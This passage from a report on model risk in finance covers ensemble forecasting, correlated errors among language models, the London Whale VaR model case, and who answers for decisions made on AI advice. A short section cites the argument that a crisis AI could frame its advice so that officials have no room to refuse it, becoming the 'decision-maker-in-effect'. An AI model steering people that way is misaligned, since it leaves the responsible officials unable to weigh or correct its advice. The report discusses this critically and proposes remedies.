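The combined forecast had 39 percent less error than the baseline, the largest reduction of any model. It was rarely the most accurate for a particular state and week, but it was the only one that ranked in the top half more than three quarters of the time. Nine of the other models did no better than the baseline overall. A health official in 2020 who had to pick one model could easily have picked one of those nine, and using the combined forecast removed that risk.

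Combining the forecasts did much less to remove errors that the models shared. The models generally forecast too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling. 15 of 26 other models beat the combined forecast in its worst week for predictions four weeks ahead, at the start of December 2020.

Forecasts of new cases were worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) examined 9.7 million of them. The Hub's combined forecast came with a range that should have contained the true figure 95 percent of the time, but in November 2020, as the winter wave began, the range for the following week contained it less than half the time. Only three of the 26 models studied assumed that people would change their behaviour during the forecast period. At state level, seven of 22 teams beat the baseline, which always predicted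 no change but represented its uncertainty more accurately.

The CDC stopped posting the case forecasts in December 2021, after several surges in which the ranges had been too narrow. For most places, the last set it posted missed the true figure at every forecast horizon. The CDC was right to withdraw the forecasts, but it did so 13 months after the first clear failure, which suggests that it had no firm trigger for withdrawal. Death forecasts stayed more accurate because new cases give several weeks' warning of deaths, while nothing comparable gives warning of cases. Australia's official forecast, which combined about three models on average, also did worst in the country's first Omicron wave, according to *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response*.

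Some of the European evidence seems to contradict the claim that diversity matters more than number. Becker and colleagues found that adding models helped, mostly up to three or four, and that mixing different types of model had no clear benefit. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, likewise found diminishing returns beyond about four. The variance formula predicts this, because four models achieve three quarters of the possible reduction whatever the correlation. The finding on diversity is a real challenge, and it shows that labels such as "statistical" and "mechanistic" are a poor guide to whether models err differently. But Becker and colleagues point out that their sample contained no near-identical models, so the finding doesn't show that five copies of one model are as good as five different ones.

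### Weather centres run both kinds

Weather centres now run AI models and physics-based models side by side every day. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run sets of forecasts from both since July 2025 (*AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, 2026). The US weather agency, NOAA, merges the two into one set, which consistently beat either kind alone in early tests (insideHPC, *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, 2025). Such hybrids also gave some of the largest and most consistent gains in the 73 studies of extreme weather reviewed in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026).

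The most useful result for choosing a challenger comes from Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*. They blended the UK Met Office's detailed physics-based forecasts of British temperatures with forecasts from the European Centre's AI model, giving 80 percent of the weight to whichever was better at each lead time. The blend beat both at every lead time from one to five days. The test slightly overstated the blend's performance, because they chose the weights using the same months they scored it on.

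The European Centre's AI and physics-based weather models made similar errors, so blending them with each other worked less well than blending either one with the Met Office's physics-based model. The AI model had probably inherited some of those errors, because it was trained on weather records that the Centre's physics-based model had helped to reconstruct. An institution that buys an AI challenger to check a conventional model should therefore ask where the AI's training data came from.

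When two models disagree, users still need a way to decide which to believe. In one comparison in Messori and colleagues' review, the physics-based forecast missed fewer extremes than the AI forecast but raised more false alarms. It was worth more where protection was cheap relative to the possible loss, while the AI forecast was worth more where protection was expensive. A bank could settle disagreements between its own models in the same way, by deciding in advance whether a miss or a false alarm would cost it more.

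### Language models that make the same mistake

Buying language models from different companies provides less diversity than it seems to. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second data set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. The models studied are now old, but the link between accuracy and shared errors gives little reason to expect newer ones to be more independent.

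Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned the variance formula round to ask how many independent models a panel is worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel did no better than its best member. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9 percent of the time.

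In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, against 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so the vote sometimes missed a correct answer that one or more models had given. Reviewing disagreements can still be worthwhile, because they help a person decide which answers to check.

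Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If each is wrong with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, the formula implies that the second model is right in

(1 − p) × (1 − ρ)

of the cases where the first is wrong. With p at 10 percent and ρ at 0.36, a challenger would expose 58 percent of the main model's errors. If a crisis raised both models' error rates to 40 percent, it would expose only 38 percent, even with the correlation unchanged.

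Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 in one test, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. Under another method of reading the models' judgements, mixed pairs did slightly worse. Accuracy mattered about as much as correlation, so a diverse but inaccurate challenger is a poor choice.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't require knowing outcomes. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. A bank could test its models the same way, with the claims that a firm will default this year and that it will not. But models that consistently get the answer backwards pass this check, and models trained to be consistent pass it most easily.

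### When institutions share the same models

An institution can diversify its own models and still leave the financial system uniform. If 20 banks each average the same five models, their forecasts improve but are all identical.

Kim and colleagues simulated this problem in hiring. Each of 20 employers chose a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked applicants at random and independently, the figure would have been 0.3 percent (0.75^20). Some of the gap is legitimate, because good judges should agree about a weak applicant, but part of it must reflect shared errors. Likewise, a sound business that every bank's model misjudges would be refused credit everywhere.

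In December 2025, the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, published a report on AI by members of its scientific committee. In their summary of the report, Cecchetti and colleagues compare firms that share a model to a biological system without diversity, which one change in the climate can destroy. They add that users who discover a flaw in a shared model might all abandon it at once, which could start a run.

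Cecchetti and colleagues favour competition policy and don't propose that regulators tell banks which models to use. They regard adjusting capital and liquidity requirements to the speed and scale of AI as the most pressing task. Larger buffers are expensive, but they don't require anyone to identify the shared flaw beforehand. Competition policy will probably work slowly, because the most capable models cost so much to build.

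Danielsson and Uthemann want central banks and regulators to build their own AI systems and connect them to those of private firms. A supervisor's system could query each bank's system on what it would do if bond prices fell by 5 percent, then add up the answers. In the earlier example of 20 banks with the same bonds, each would report a sale of $500 million, and the supervisor would see the combined $10 billion before anyone sold. Authorities could train such a system without pooling confidential data if each trained on its own records and shared only the resulting model parameters.

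The proposal addresses the right gap. But a bank's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it does when its survival is at stake, and its managers may change the system's instructions during the crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann also concede that central banks will probably have to rely on outside suppliers. The supervisor's system could then share the blind spots of the systems it monitors.

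### The dispute over the Federal Reserve's models

Supervisors can themselves make banks' models more alike. The Federal Reserve runs annual stress tests, which estimate how much large banks would lose in a severe recession, and uses the results to set capital requirements. For years it published only partial descriptions of its models. In a 2019 policy statement, it warned that full disclosure could lead to a "model monoculture", in which banks copied its models instead of developing their own and so missed risks specific to their business.

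Banking groups sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024 over the secrecy of its stress-test models. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models and invite comments on them. Michael Barr, one of its governors, dissented.

Banks have a fair argument for publishing the models that determine how much capital they need, because outsiders can't effectively challenge a model they can't see. But publication also makes a model easier to exploit. Suppose that two kinds of loan would each lose 10 percent in a recession, but the published model predicts only 5 percent for one of them. Banks that move $100 billion from the other kind into that one will report $5 billion less in expected losses, while their real risk stays the same. If all banks do this, they will all be exposed to the same model error. Publishing the models after each test and changing them regularly would allow some scrutiny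 while limiting this exploitation, though banks would still learn which errors tend to persist.

### Haldane's case for simple rules

Another way to handle uncertain models is to set some limits without them. The best-known argument for this is a 2012 speech by Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability. He pointed out that calculating a frisbee's flight takes difficult physics, but a dog can catch one by running at a speed that keeps its angle of gaze to the frisbee roughly constant. Haldane thought bank regulators had forgotten that simple rules can handle complex problems. The first Basel capital rules, in 1988, took up 30 pages, and Basel III took up 616.

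The argument for simple rules is also statistical. A complex rule has more quantities to estimate, and where data are scarce, as they are for crises, the errors in those estimates can outweigh the benefit of the extra detail. In finance, for example, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal estimated in 2009 that a standard method for choosing the best mix of 25 assets would need about 250 years of monthly data to beat putting an equal amount in each.

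Haldane's preferred rule was the leverage ratio, a bank's capital divided by its total assets and other exposures, with no adjustment for risk. Among about 100 large banks, this ratio at the end of 2006 predicted which ones would later get into trouble better than the official risk-weighted ratio did. A leverage ratio would also have counted every dollar of UBS's super-senior tranches, which the bank's value-at-risk model had treated as almost riskless. But the evidence comes from one crisis, in which the assets that models rated safest caused the damage. The next crisis might start with loans that everyone knows are risky, in which case a risk-weighted measure would do better.

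### The leverage ratio and the output floor

Regulators adopted simple limits to supplement models. Basel III requires capital of at least 3 percent of total exposures. The final Basel reforms, agreed in 2017, added an output floor for banks that use their own models to calculate risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. The floor stops that total from falling below 72.5 percent of what the regulators' standard formula gives.

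Suppose a bank has $1,000 billion of assets and must hold capital equal to 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Its model puts risk-weighted assets at $200 billion, while the standard formula gives $400 billion.

| Rule | Calculation | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's model alone | 10 percent of $200 billion | $20 billion |
| Output floor | 10 percent of 72.5 percent of $400 billion | $29 billion |
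| Leverage ratio | 3 percent of $1,000 billion | $30 billion |

The bank has to meet the highest figure, so it needs $30 billion. If the model is badly wrong, the bank can absorb a loss of 3 percent of its assets instead of 2, a modest improvement that doesn't depend on anyone noticing the error.

Critics reply that simple limits don't match capital to risk. Under the leverage ratio, $100 billion of government bonds and $100 billion of loans to struggling firms both need $3 billion of capital. A bank constrained by that ratio has a reason to replace the bonds with the loans, which earn more. The output floor reduces this problem, and the leverage ratio in turn limits gaming of the floor. If the standard formula counts the bonds at zero and the loans in full, the swap raises the floor's requirement in the example from $29 billion to $36.25 billion.

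A simple rule such as the leverage ratio is easy to check, but banks can also easily search it for gaps, so it doesn't completely prevent them from working around it. Danielsson and Uthemann expect banks to use AI to find forms of borrowing that the ratio treats more leniently, perhaps through derivatives.

Simple limits can also work badly in a crisis. In the spring of 2020, deposits poured into US banks, which put much of the money into government bonds and central bank reserves. The leverage ratio gave these safe assets the same weight as riskier ones, so the Federal Reserve temporarily left the bonds and reserves out of the calculation.

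US regulators permanently loosened the leverage ratio in November 2025. From April 2026, the requirement for the main banking subsidiaries of the largest US groups fell from 6 percent to at most 4 percent. The regulators argued that a backstop should not normally be the tightest constraint, because when it is, it discourages banks from holding and trading government bonds. Further proposals to loosen the simple limits followed in 2026.

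The regulators' argument is sound for an ordinary year, but a backstop is meant to protect against years when the risk weights are wrong. Lowering it by a third reduces that protection, cutting the minimum for a subsidiary with $1,000 billion of exposures from $60 billion to $40 billion. Leaving government bonds out of the ratio would have met much of the regulators' concern without lowering the requirement for every other asset, though government bonds can lose value too, as they did when interest rates rose in 2022.

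Backstops outside capital rules involve a similar choice. The bank in the credit-limit example could bar the system from changing any firm's limit by more than 20 percent in one night without a review. That would have stopped the cut from $25 million to $5 million, but it would not have prevented the failure to act on the airline. A cap on total lending to any one industry would have limited the airline loss without anyone having to predict it. Both rules would sometimes block sensible decisions, so the bank would have to make them loose enough that officers don't routinely waive them.

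## Who answers for decisions made on a model's advice

A cap on lending to airlines protects a bank only if someone has to answer for lifting it. The other safeguards also depend on the people who approve models, respond to triggers and sign overrides. Answering for a decision means having to explain it afterwards and accept the consequences. This is hard to arrange when a decision is based on a model's advice, because many people contribute to the decision and no one makes all of it.

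### What each person knows and can change

On the first morning of the crisis, the credit-limit system described earlier has recommended 2,400 changes overnight. The bank may have bought part of the system from a vendor.

| Who | What they know that morning | What they can change that day |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | How it built its part of the system, but little about this bank's customers | The product, often for all its clients at once |
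| Developer at the bank | Which records and assumptions the system rests on | The code, though refitting has to wait for new defaults |
| Validator | The weaknesses noted at approval | The approval, if the bank lets validators withdraw it |
| Credit officer | The news, and whatever a customer says on the phone | One recommendation at a time |
| Head of lending | How many changes are waiting and how many customers have complained | How far the bank relies on the system |
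| Board | What executives have reported | The bank's appetite for risk and its executives, though rarely within a day |
| Supervisor | The condition of many banks, but few details of any one model | Rules and capital requirements for all of them |

Together, these people could limit the bank's losses on the airline. The officers know its planes are grounded, the validator has reported that the system ignores a customer's line of business, and the head of lending could freeze airline credit within the hour. But the officers have probably never read the validator's report, and the head of lending may not have read it since the system was approved. Those who understand the model best have little power over the decision, so someone has to be responsible for bringing their knowledge to the person who makes it.

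### JPMorgan's new model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on trades by a small team in London. The fullest account, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), draws on nearly 90,000 documents. Markets were fairly calm, so this was not a crisis in the sense used here, but the documents show what people at almost every point in the chain of decisions knew and did.

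The traders worked for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which managed about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. They traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. The limit on one-day VaR at 95 percent confidence was $95 million for the office and $125 million for the whole bank. On 16 January 2012 the traders' purchases pushed VaR over both limits, and the bank stayed over its limit for four days.

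On 23 January, risk staff asked Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, to raise the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month, though the bank could have told the traders to sell instead. They explained that a new model was awaiting approval and would cut the investment office's VaR by 44 percent. Both men replied, "I approve." Dimon later told the subcommittee that he could not recall the details of this decision, and that such decisions normally took seconds because he relied on his risk team.

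The new model took effect from 27 January, and the office's VaR for that day fell from $132 million to $66 million. The positions had not changed, but the office went from 39 percent over its limit to 31 percent under it. Risk staff had recommended lowering the limit to $70 million at the same time, but the bank never did. Even that limit would have been too loose, because the positions that broke the old limit measured only $66 million under the new model. By the end of March the portfolio's net size had tripled, from $51 billion to $157 billion. On 6 April its VaR was $68 million under the new model and would have been $192 million under the old one.

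### How the model passed review

Patrick Hagan, the analyst who built the model, worked with the traders and had never designed a VaR model before. He told the subcommittee that the traders' manager had pressed for quick results. In his description of the method, Hagan predicted that it would produce higher VaR figures. When the figures came out lower, he could not explain why, because he had never fully understood the old model.

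The bank's independent model review group found problems and asked for plans to fix them, but it approved the model before anyone had carried out the plans, and nobody ever did. The bank also skipped its usual step of running a new model beside the old one for several months. Hagan typed trading data into spreadsheets by hand, and the calculations contained an error that probably halved the estimated volatility.

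The traders had some reason to want a new model. According to Hagan, losses had not exceeded the old model's VaR on any day in the previous year, when an accurate 95 percent model should have produced 12 or 13 such days. If days are independent, an accurate model would have about a three in a million chance of producing none. That justified studying the old model, but not replacing it in a hurry during a breach of the limits.

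A second model, the comprehensive risk measure, estimates what a portfolio could lose over a year in very bad conditions. In early March its estimate was $6.3 billion. The investment office's chief market risk officer wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The bank's head of model risk answered that the model had not changed and that the traders had added $33 billion of positions. Hagan then proposed sorting the positions between two risk measures in whichever way required the least capital. The $6.3 billion estimate was close to the eventual loss partly by luck, since the measure describes an extreme year and this was a mild one. The sharp rise in the measure was still a reason to stop buying.

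The bank's supervisor, the OCC, also had a chance to object. JPMorgan had sent it copies of the internal emails about the new model, but the OCC asked no questions at the time. It later called the bank's management of VaR models an "unsafe and unsound banking practice".

### Who paid and who was blamed

JPMorgan went back to its old VaR model in May 2012. Its *CIO Task Force Update* described the investment office's judgement, execution and escalation as poor, and the bank replaced the office's leaders. In September 2013 it agreed to pay four US and UK regulators about $920 million, or about 15 percent of the trading loss. Shareholders paid for both the penalties and the loss. The board halved Dimon's pay for 2012. US prosecutors charged two of the office's former employees with hiding losses, but the charges did not concern the approval of the VaR model, and prosecutors dropped them in 2017.

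The London Whale affair takes its name from the press's nickname for one trader, Bruno Iksil, who ran the strategy. But the chief executive, the chief risk officer, the model reviewers and the OCC had each received information that should have led them to ask questions. The Senate subcommittee therefore recommended that regulators investigate new models that substantially lower a bank's measured risk. This kind of rule is easier to enforce than a general duty of care, because a 50 percent drop in VaR overnight is easy to spot.

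### Named managers in the UK

The UK created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime after regulators struggled to hold individual bankers responsible in the 2008 crisis. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can act against a manager personally if something goes wrong in that area. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the manager's main protection is to have taken "reasonable steps" to keep the business under control. The Prudential Regulation Authority also expects a bank to name a senior manager with overall responsibility for managing model risk, under its model risk principles (SS1/23).

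Whether a manager took reasonable steps is a sensible test in a crisis because the manager can pass it even if the model fails. A head of lending would have a good defence if they had set triggers and tested a fallback, but not if they had never asked what would happen if the system broke down.

The regime is less clear about which manager is responsible for an AI system. Addleshaw Goddard's *Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct, has ruled out a dedicated role for AI, and that the work falls broadly to the heads of operations and risk. In the credit-limit example, the chief operations officer signed the vendor's contract, the chief risk officer runs model risk management, and the head of lending uses the output. Each could plausibly say one of the others should have acted. A bank can settle this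 by writing into one manager's statement that he or she decides whether to suspend the system.

Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the regulators in January 2026 for taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It wanted the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how existing rules, including the senior managers regime, apply to AI. It wanted the Treasury to designate the main AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the same deadline, which would give regulators powers over them. It also called for stress tests to prepare firms for AI-driven market shocks. Breeden (2026) rejected the criticism on behalf of the Bank of England on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, listing surveys, roundtables, scenario analysis and joint work with foreign authorities to simulate whether AI trading agents would herd. By then the Treasury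 had not designated any provider.

The Bank of England was doing a great deal, but most of it was gathering information, and little of it gave any particular person a new duty. Firms had wanted it that way. The Bank's *FS2/23* (2023) summarised responses to an earlier consultation, in which respondents thought that existing governance and the senior managers regime were enough for AI. By early 2026 firms were less sure. In its submission to the regulator, *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, the trade body TheCityUK asked for clarity on how the regime applies when technology providers are unregulated and supply chains are complex.

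The FCA published its promised guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October 2026 and updated it on 1 December. It gives examples of good and poor practice rather than new rules. It also warns about "overreliance" on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026). The lawyer David Rundle argued that the findings shed little light on what regulators expect (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). Examples can show a manager what careful firms do, but they are less useful for predicting which steps a regulator would accept as reasonable after a crisis. International standards are at an earlier stage. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, began consulting in June on 12 practices for senior managers, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial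 institutions* (2026).

### Softer wording in the US, later dates in the EU

The US guidance of April 2026 lets banks decide whether to assign responsibility for their models. The Federal Reserve and other regulators wrote that model risk management "benefits from" clear roles and well-defined accountability, and that good practice identifies who is responsible for each stage of a model's life. The OCC's November framework for examiners uses similar wording, and Morrison Foerster notes that boards and senior managers "may" identify accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI. Banks that already do this are unaffected, but at a bank that doesn't, an examiner has little basis for objecting until poor management of models has become unsafe or broken a law.

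The EU's AI Act relies less on named executives and more on duties attached to the system. Providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, resist relying on them too much, and override or stop them. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must monitor them, suspend any that present a serious risk, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. In the credit-limit example, a bank that gave its officers two minutes per case would struggle to argue that they had real oversight.

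The EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The duties for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. Until these duties start, deployers' main relevant duty is to support their staff's understanding of AI, a requirement that the Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) describes as slightly amended but still in force.

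The Act will also leave gaps in banking after 2027. Its credit category covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, so it doesn't cover a system that sets credit limits for businesses or a VaR model like JPMorgan's. EU banks still depend on banking rules for those.

### What the vendor answers for

None of these regimes makes a vendor answer for a bank's decisions. The UK's senior managers regime covers people at regulated firms, and companies that sell language models usually aren't regulated firms. Vendors' liability therefore depends mostly on contracts, which often cap it at about the fees paid. Suppose the bank pays $2 million a year for its system, with liability capped at a year's fees, and bad limits cost it $200 million. The vendor would pay at most 1 percent of the loss.

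There is a case for making the bank, rather than the vendor, answer for losses. The bank chose to rely on the model and knows what it uses it for, while a vendor exposed to every client's losses would charge far more or refuse to sell. But only the vendor can repair the model, and in a crisis all its clients may need the repair at once. The bank can't negotiate for priority at that point, so the contract has to specify in advance how fast the vendor must respond and whether it may change the model without notice.

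The UK's powers over critical third parties may not fill this gap. They are meant to protect the financial system from failures or disruptions in a provider's services. An outage clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a model that stays online and gives every bank the same bad advice does.

### Why following the model is safer

An officer deciding whether to override the system will probably think about blame as well as losses. Let B₁ be the blame for an override that turns out to be wrong, and B₂ the blame for following a recommendation that turns out to be wrong. If p is the chance that the system is wrong, an officer who wants only to avoid blame will override when

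p > B₁ / (B₁ + B₂)

By the earlier cost comparison, the bank wants its officers to override the system whenever p, the chance that it is wrong, is above 20 percent. But if a wrong override brings nine times as much blame as following bad advice, an officer trying to avoid blame will override only when p is above 90 percent. When the skilled officer in the earlier example had doubts in the crisis, there was a 72 percent chance that the system was wrong, yet even that officer would follow its advice.

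There are good reasons to expect B₁ to be larger. An officer who overrides the system puts their own name on the decision, while one who follows it is applying the bank's policy and can point to a validation report. If the system was wrong, officers at other banks probably made the same mistake. John Maynard Keynes observed in 1931 that a "sound" banker is one who is ruined in the conventional way, along with everyone else, so that nobody can blame him. A correct override may also go unrecognized, because when an officer keeps a sound firm's credit open and the firm survives, nobody sees the bankruptcy that the override prevented.

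JPMorgan's staff replaced the VaR model that showed too much risk, dismissed the second model when it gave a warning, and defended the one that let the traders continue. So the threat of blame doesn't always make people follow the model they are given. If they have a choice, they may look for one that supports what they already want to do, and its output then protects them from blame.

### Crumple zones and advice nobody can refuse

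Sometimes the person nearest the system gets the blame even after following it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the plane. Much of the public account focused more on their mistakes than on the automation that had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

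The ten credit officers could end up in the same position. They signed 2,400 decisions, so an investigator could conclude that they failed to check the system properly. The managers who gave them two minutes per case signed none of those decisions. Iksil is a poorer example, because he had far more control over his trading positions than an officer has over the credit system.

Elish's argument can be reconciled with the idea that following a model is safe, because that safety depends on how the organisation reacts. While the organisation stands by the model, everyone who followed it can defend themselves by saying so. Once the organisation needs to show that the model was sound and someone misused it, this defence is weakest for the last person to sign off.

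Daníelsson and colleagues argued in a 2023 keynote that authorities will need AI to resolve crises, and that it may present its advice in a way that leaves them no room to reject it, making it the "decision-maker-in-effect". Suppose a central bank has until Monday morning to choose between rescuing a failing bank and closing it. Its AI system has traced thousands of loans and recommends a rescue. The staff can't repeat the analysis over a weekend, and nobody has prepared the case for closure. The governor is formally free to refuse the advice but would have no analysis to justify doing so.

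Daníelsson and colleagues add that AI can't be held to account and gives its operators some deniability. They judge that an authority could clearly assign responsibility for mistakes in routine forecasting, but that responsibility would often be unclear when a large bank fails, and unclear even afterwards in a global crisis. Part of this problem is older than AI, since finance ministers have always depended on briefings they couldn't check. A governor can, however, ask two groups of officials to argue for different options. The governor could also require the AI system, or a second one, to prepare the best case for closure before seeing either recommendation.

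### Review at each step or accountability for the whole

In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (May 2026), Alexander reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board thought overall accountability was more important than a human in the loop. There are strong reasons for this view. Reviewers often make good models' results worse, can't keep up with agents that act in seconds, and may serve mainly to take the blame when the system fails. Executives can refuse to buy the system, suspend it or hire more officers, which reviewers can't do.

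Accountability works through consequences, which come after the harm and may be too unlikely to change behaviour. If a country has a crisis about once in 43 years, an executive who stays four years has about a 9 percent chance of seeing one. If regulators punish the responsible executive in one crisis out of five, the chance of punishment is under 2 percent, while employing fewer reviewers saves money every year. Regulators can make consequences more likely by holding executives to account for their preparations in ordinary years, before harm occurs.

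Individual review can also stop a particular harm before it happens. Child-welfare call workers in Allegheny County caught some wrong scores because they could hear the call and read the family's file, which no executive could have done for thousands of reports. A family or firm affected by a decision can also reasonably ask that somebody look at its case.

The London Whale case is evidence against relying only on model reviewers or only on identifiable executives. JPMorgan had both, but the reviewers approved the model under pressure, and the executives approved the higher limit in a two-word email.

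The OCC's framework distinguishes approval of each output before use from active monitoring by someone with the "practical ability to intervene", and it suggests choosing between them by consequences, reversibility and volume, among other factors. The bank could combine the two by requiring approval for any cut large enough to cause a default and monitoring the rest. The accountable executive should then also answer for the conditions of review, including how many cases each officer gets. If 2,400 recommendations arrive for ten officers, the executive, not the officers, has to decide whether to delay the changes, suspend the system or accept that nobody will really check the recommendations, and is responsible for that decision.

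### Judging decisions by what people knew

Banks could reduce the bias towards following models by recording both the advice staff followed and the advice they overrode, then judging each decision by the information available at the time. Suppose that in each of 100 similar cases, the evidence gives a 30 percent chance that the system is wrong. As before, a wrong override causes a loss of 1, and following a wrong recommendation causes a loss of 4.

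| Officer's choice in all 100 cases | Mistakes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the system | 30 | 120 |
| Override it | 70 | 70 |

Overriding is the better policy, although it is wrong 70 times out of 100. A manager who reviewed the overrides one at a time, knowing how each turned out, would find mostly mistakes and probably tell the officer to stop. If the bank records only overrides, the manager won't see the 30 costly mistakes that come from following the model.

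A useful record would include the recommendation, what the officer knew, how long the officer had, and the reason for the decision, even when the officer followed the recommendation. Software can capture most of this, as in the logging scheme that Tempest-Walters proposed. In a crisis nobody has time to write reasons for 2,400 decisions, but the time spent on each would show whether anyone had long enough to review it.

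In the JPMorgan investigation, emails established that Dimon and Hogan knew about the predicted 44 percent fall in VaR when they raised the limit, even though several former London employees declined to be interviewed and were beyond the reach of a subpoena. Given what Dimon and Hogan knew then, and regardless of the later loss, it was a mistake to approve the increase without asking why VaR would fall.

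Records have weaknesses too. People who expect their reasons to be read may write them to protect themselves, and a bank's lawyers may discourage staff from putting doubts about a model in writing. A reviewer who knows the outcome will find it hard to ignore, so the bank should remove outcomes from the files before anyone judges them. Even then, someone has to estimate how likely the model was to be wrong, and in new conditions one careful person could say 10 percent and another 50 percent.

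Good records can also fail to identify anyone at fault. In the earlier example, 20 banks holding the same bonds all sold when their models' estimates of risk doubled, and together caused a crash. Each bank's file would show a reasonable decision that kept the bank within its limit. Only a supervisor could have seen the combined sales coming, so supervisors need to keep records of what they knew and what they chose not to do.
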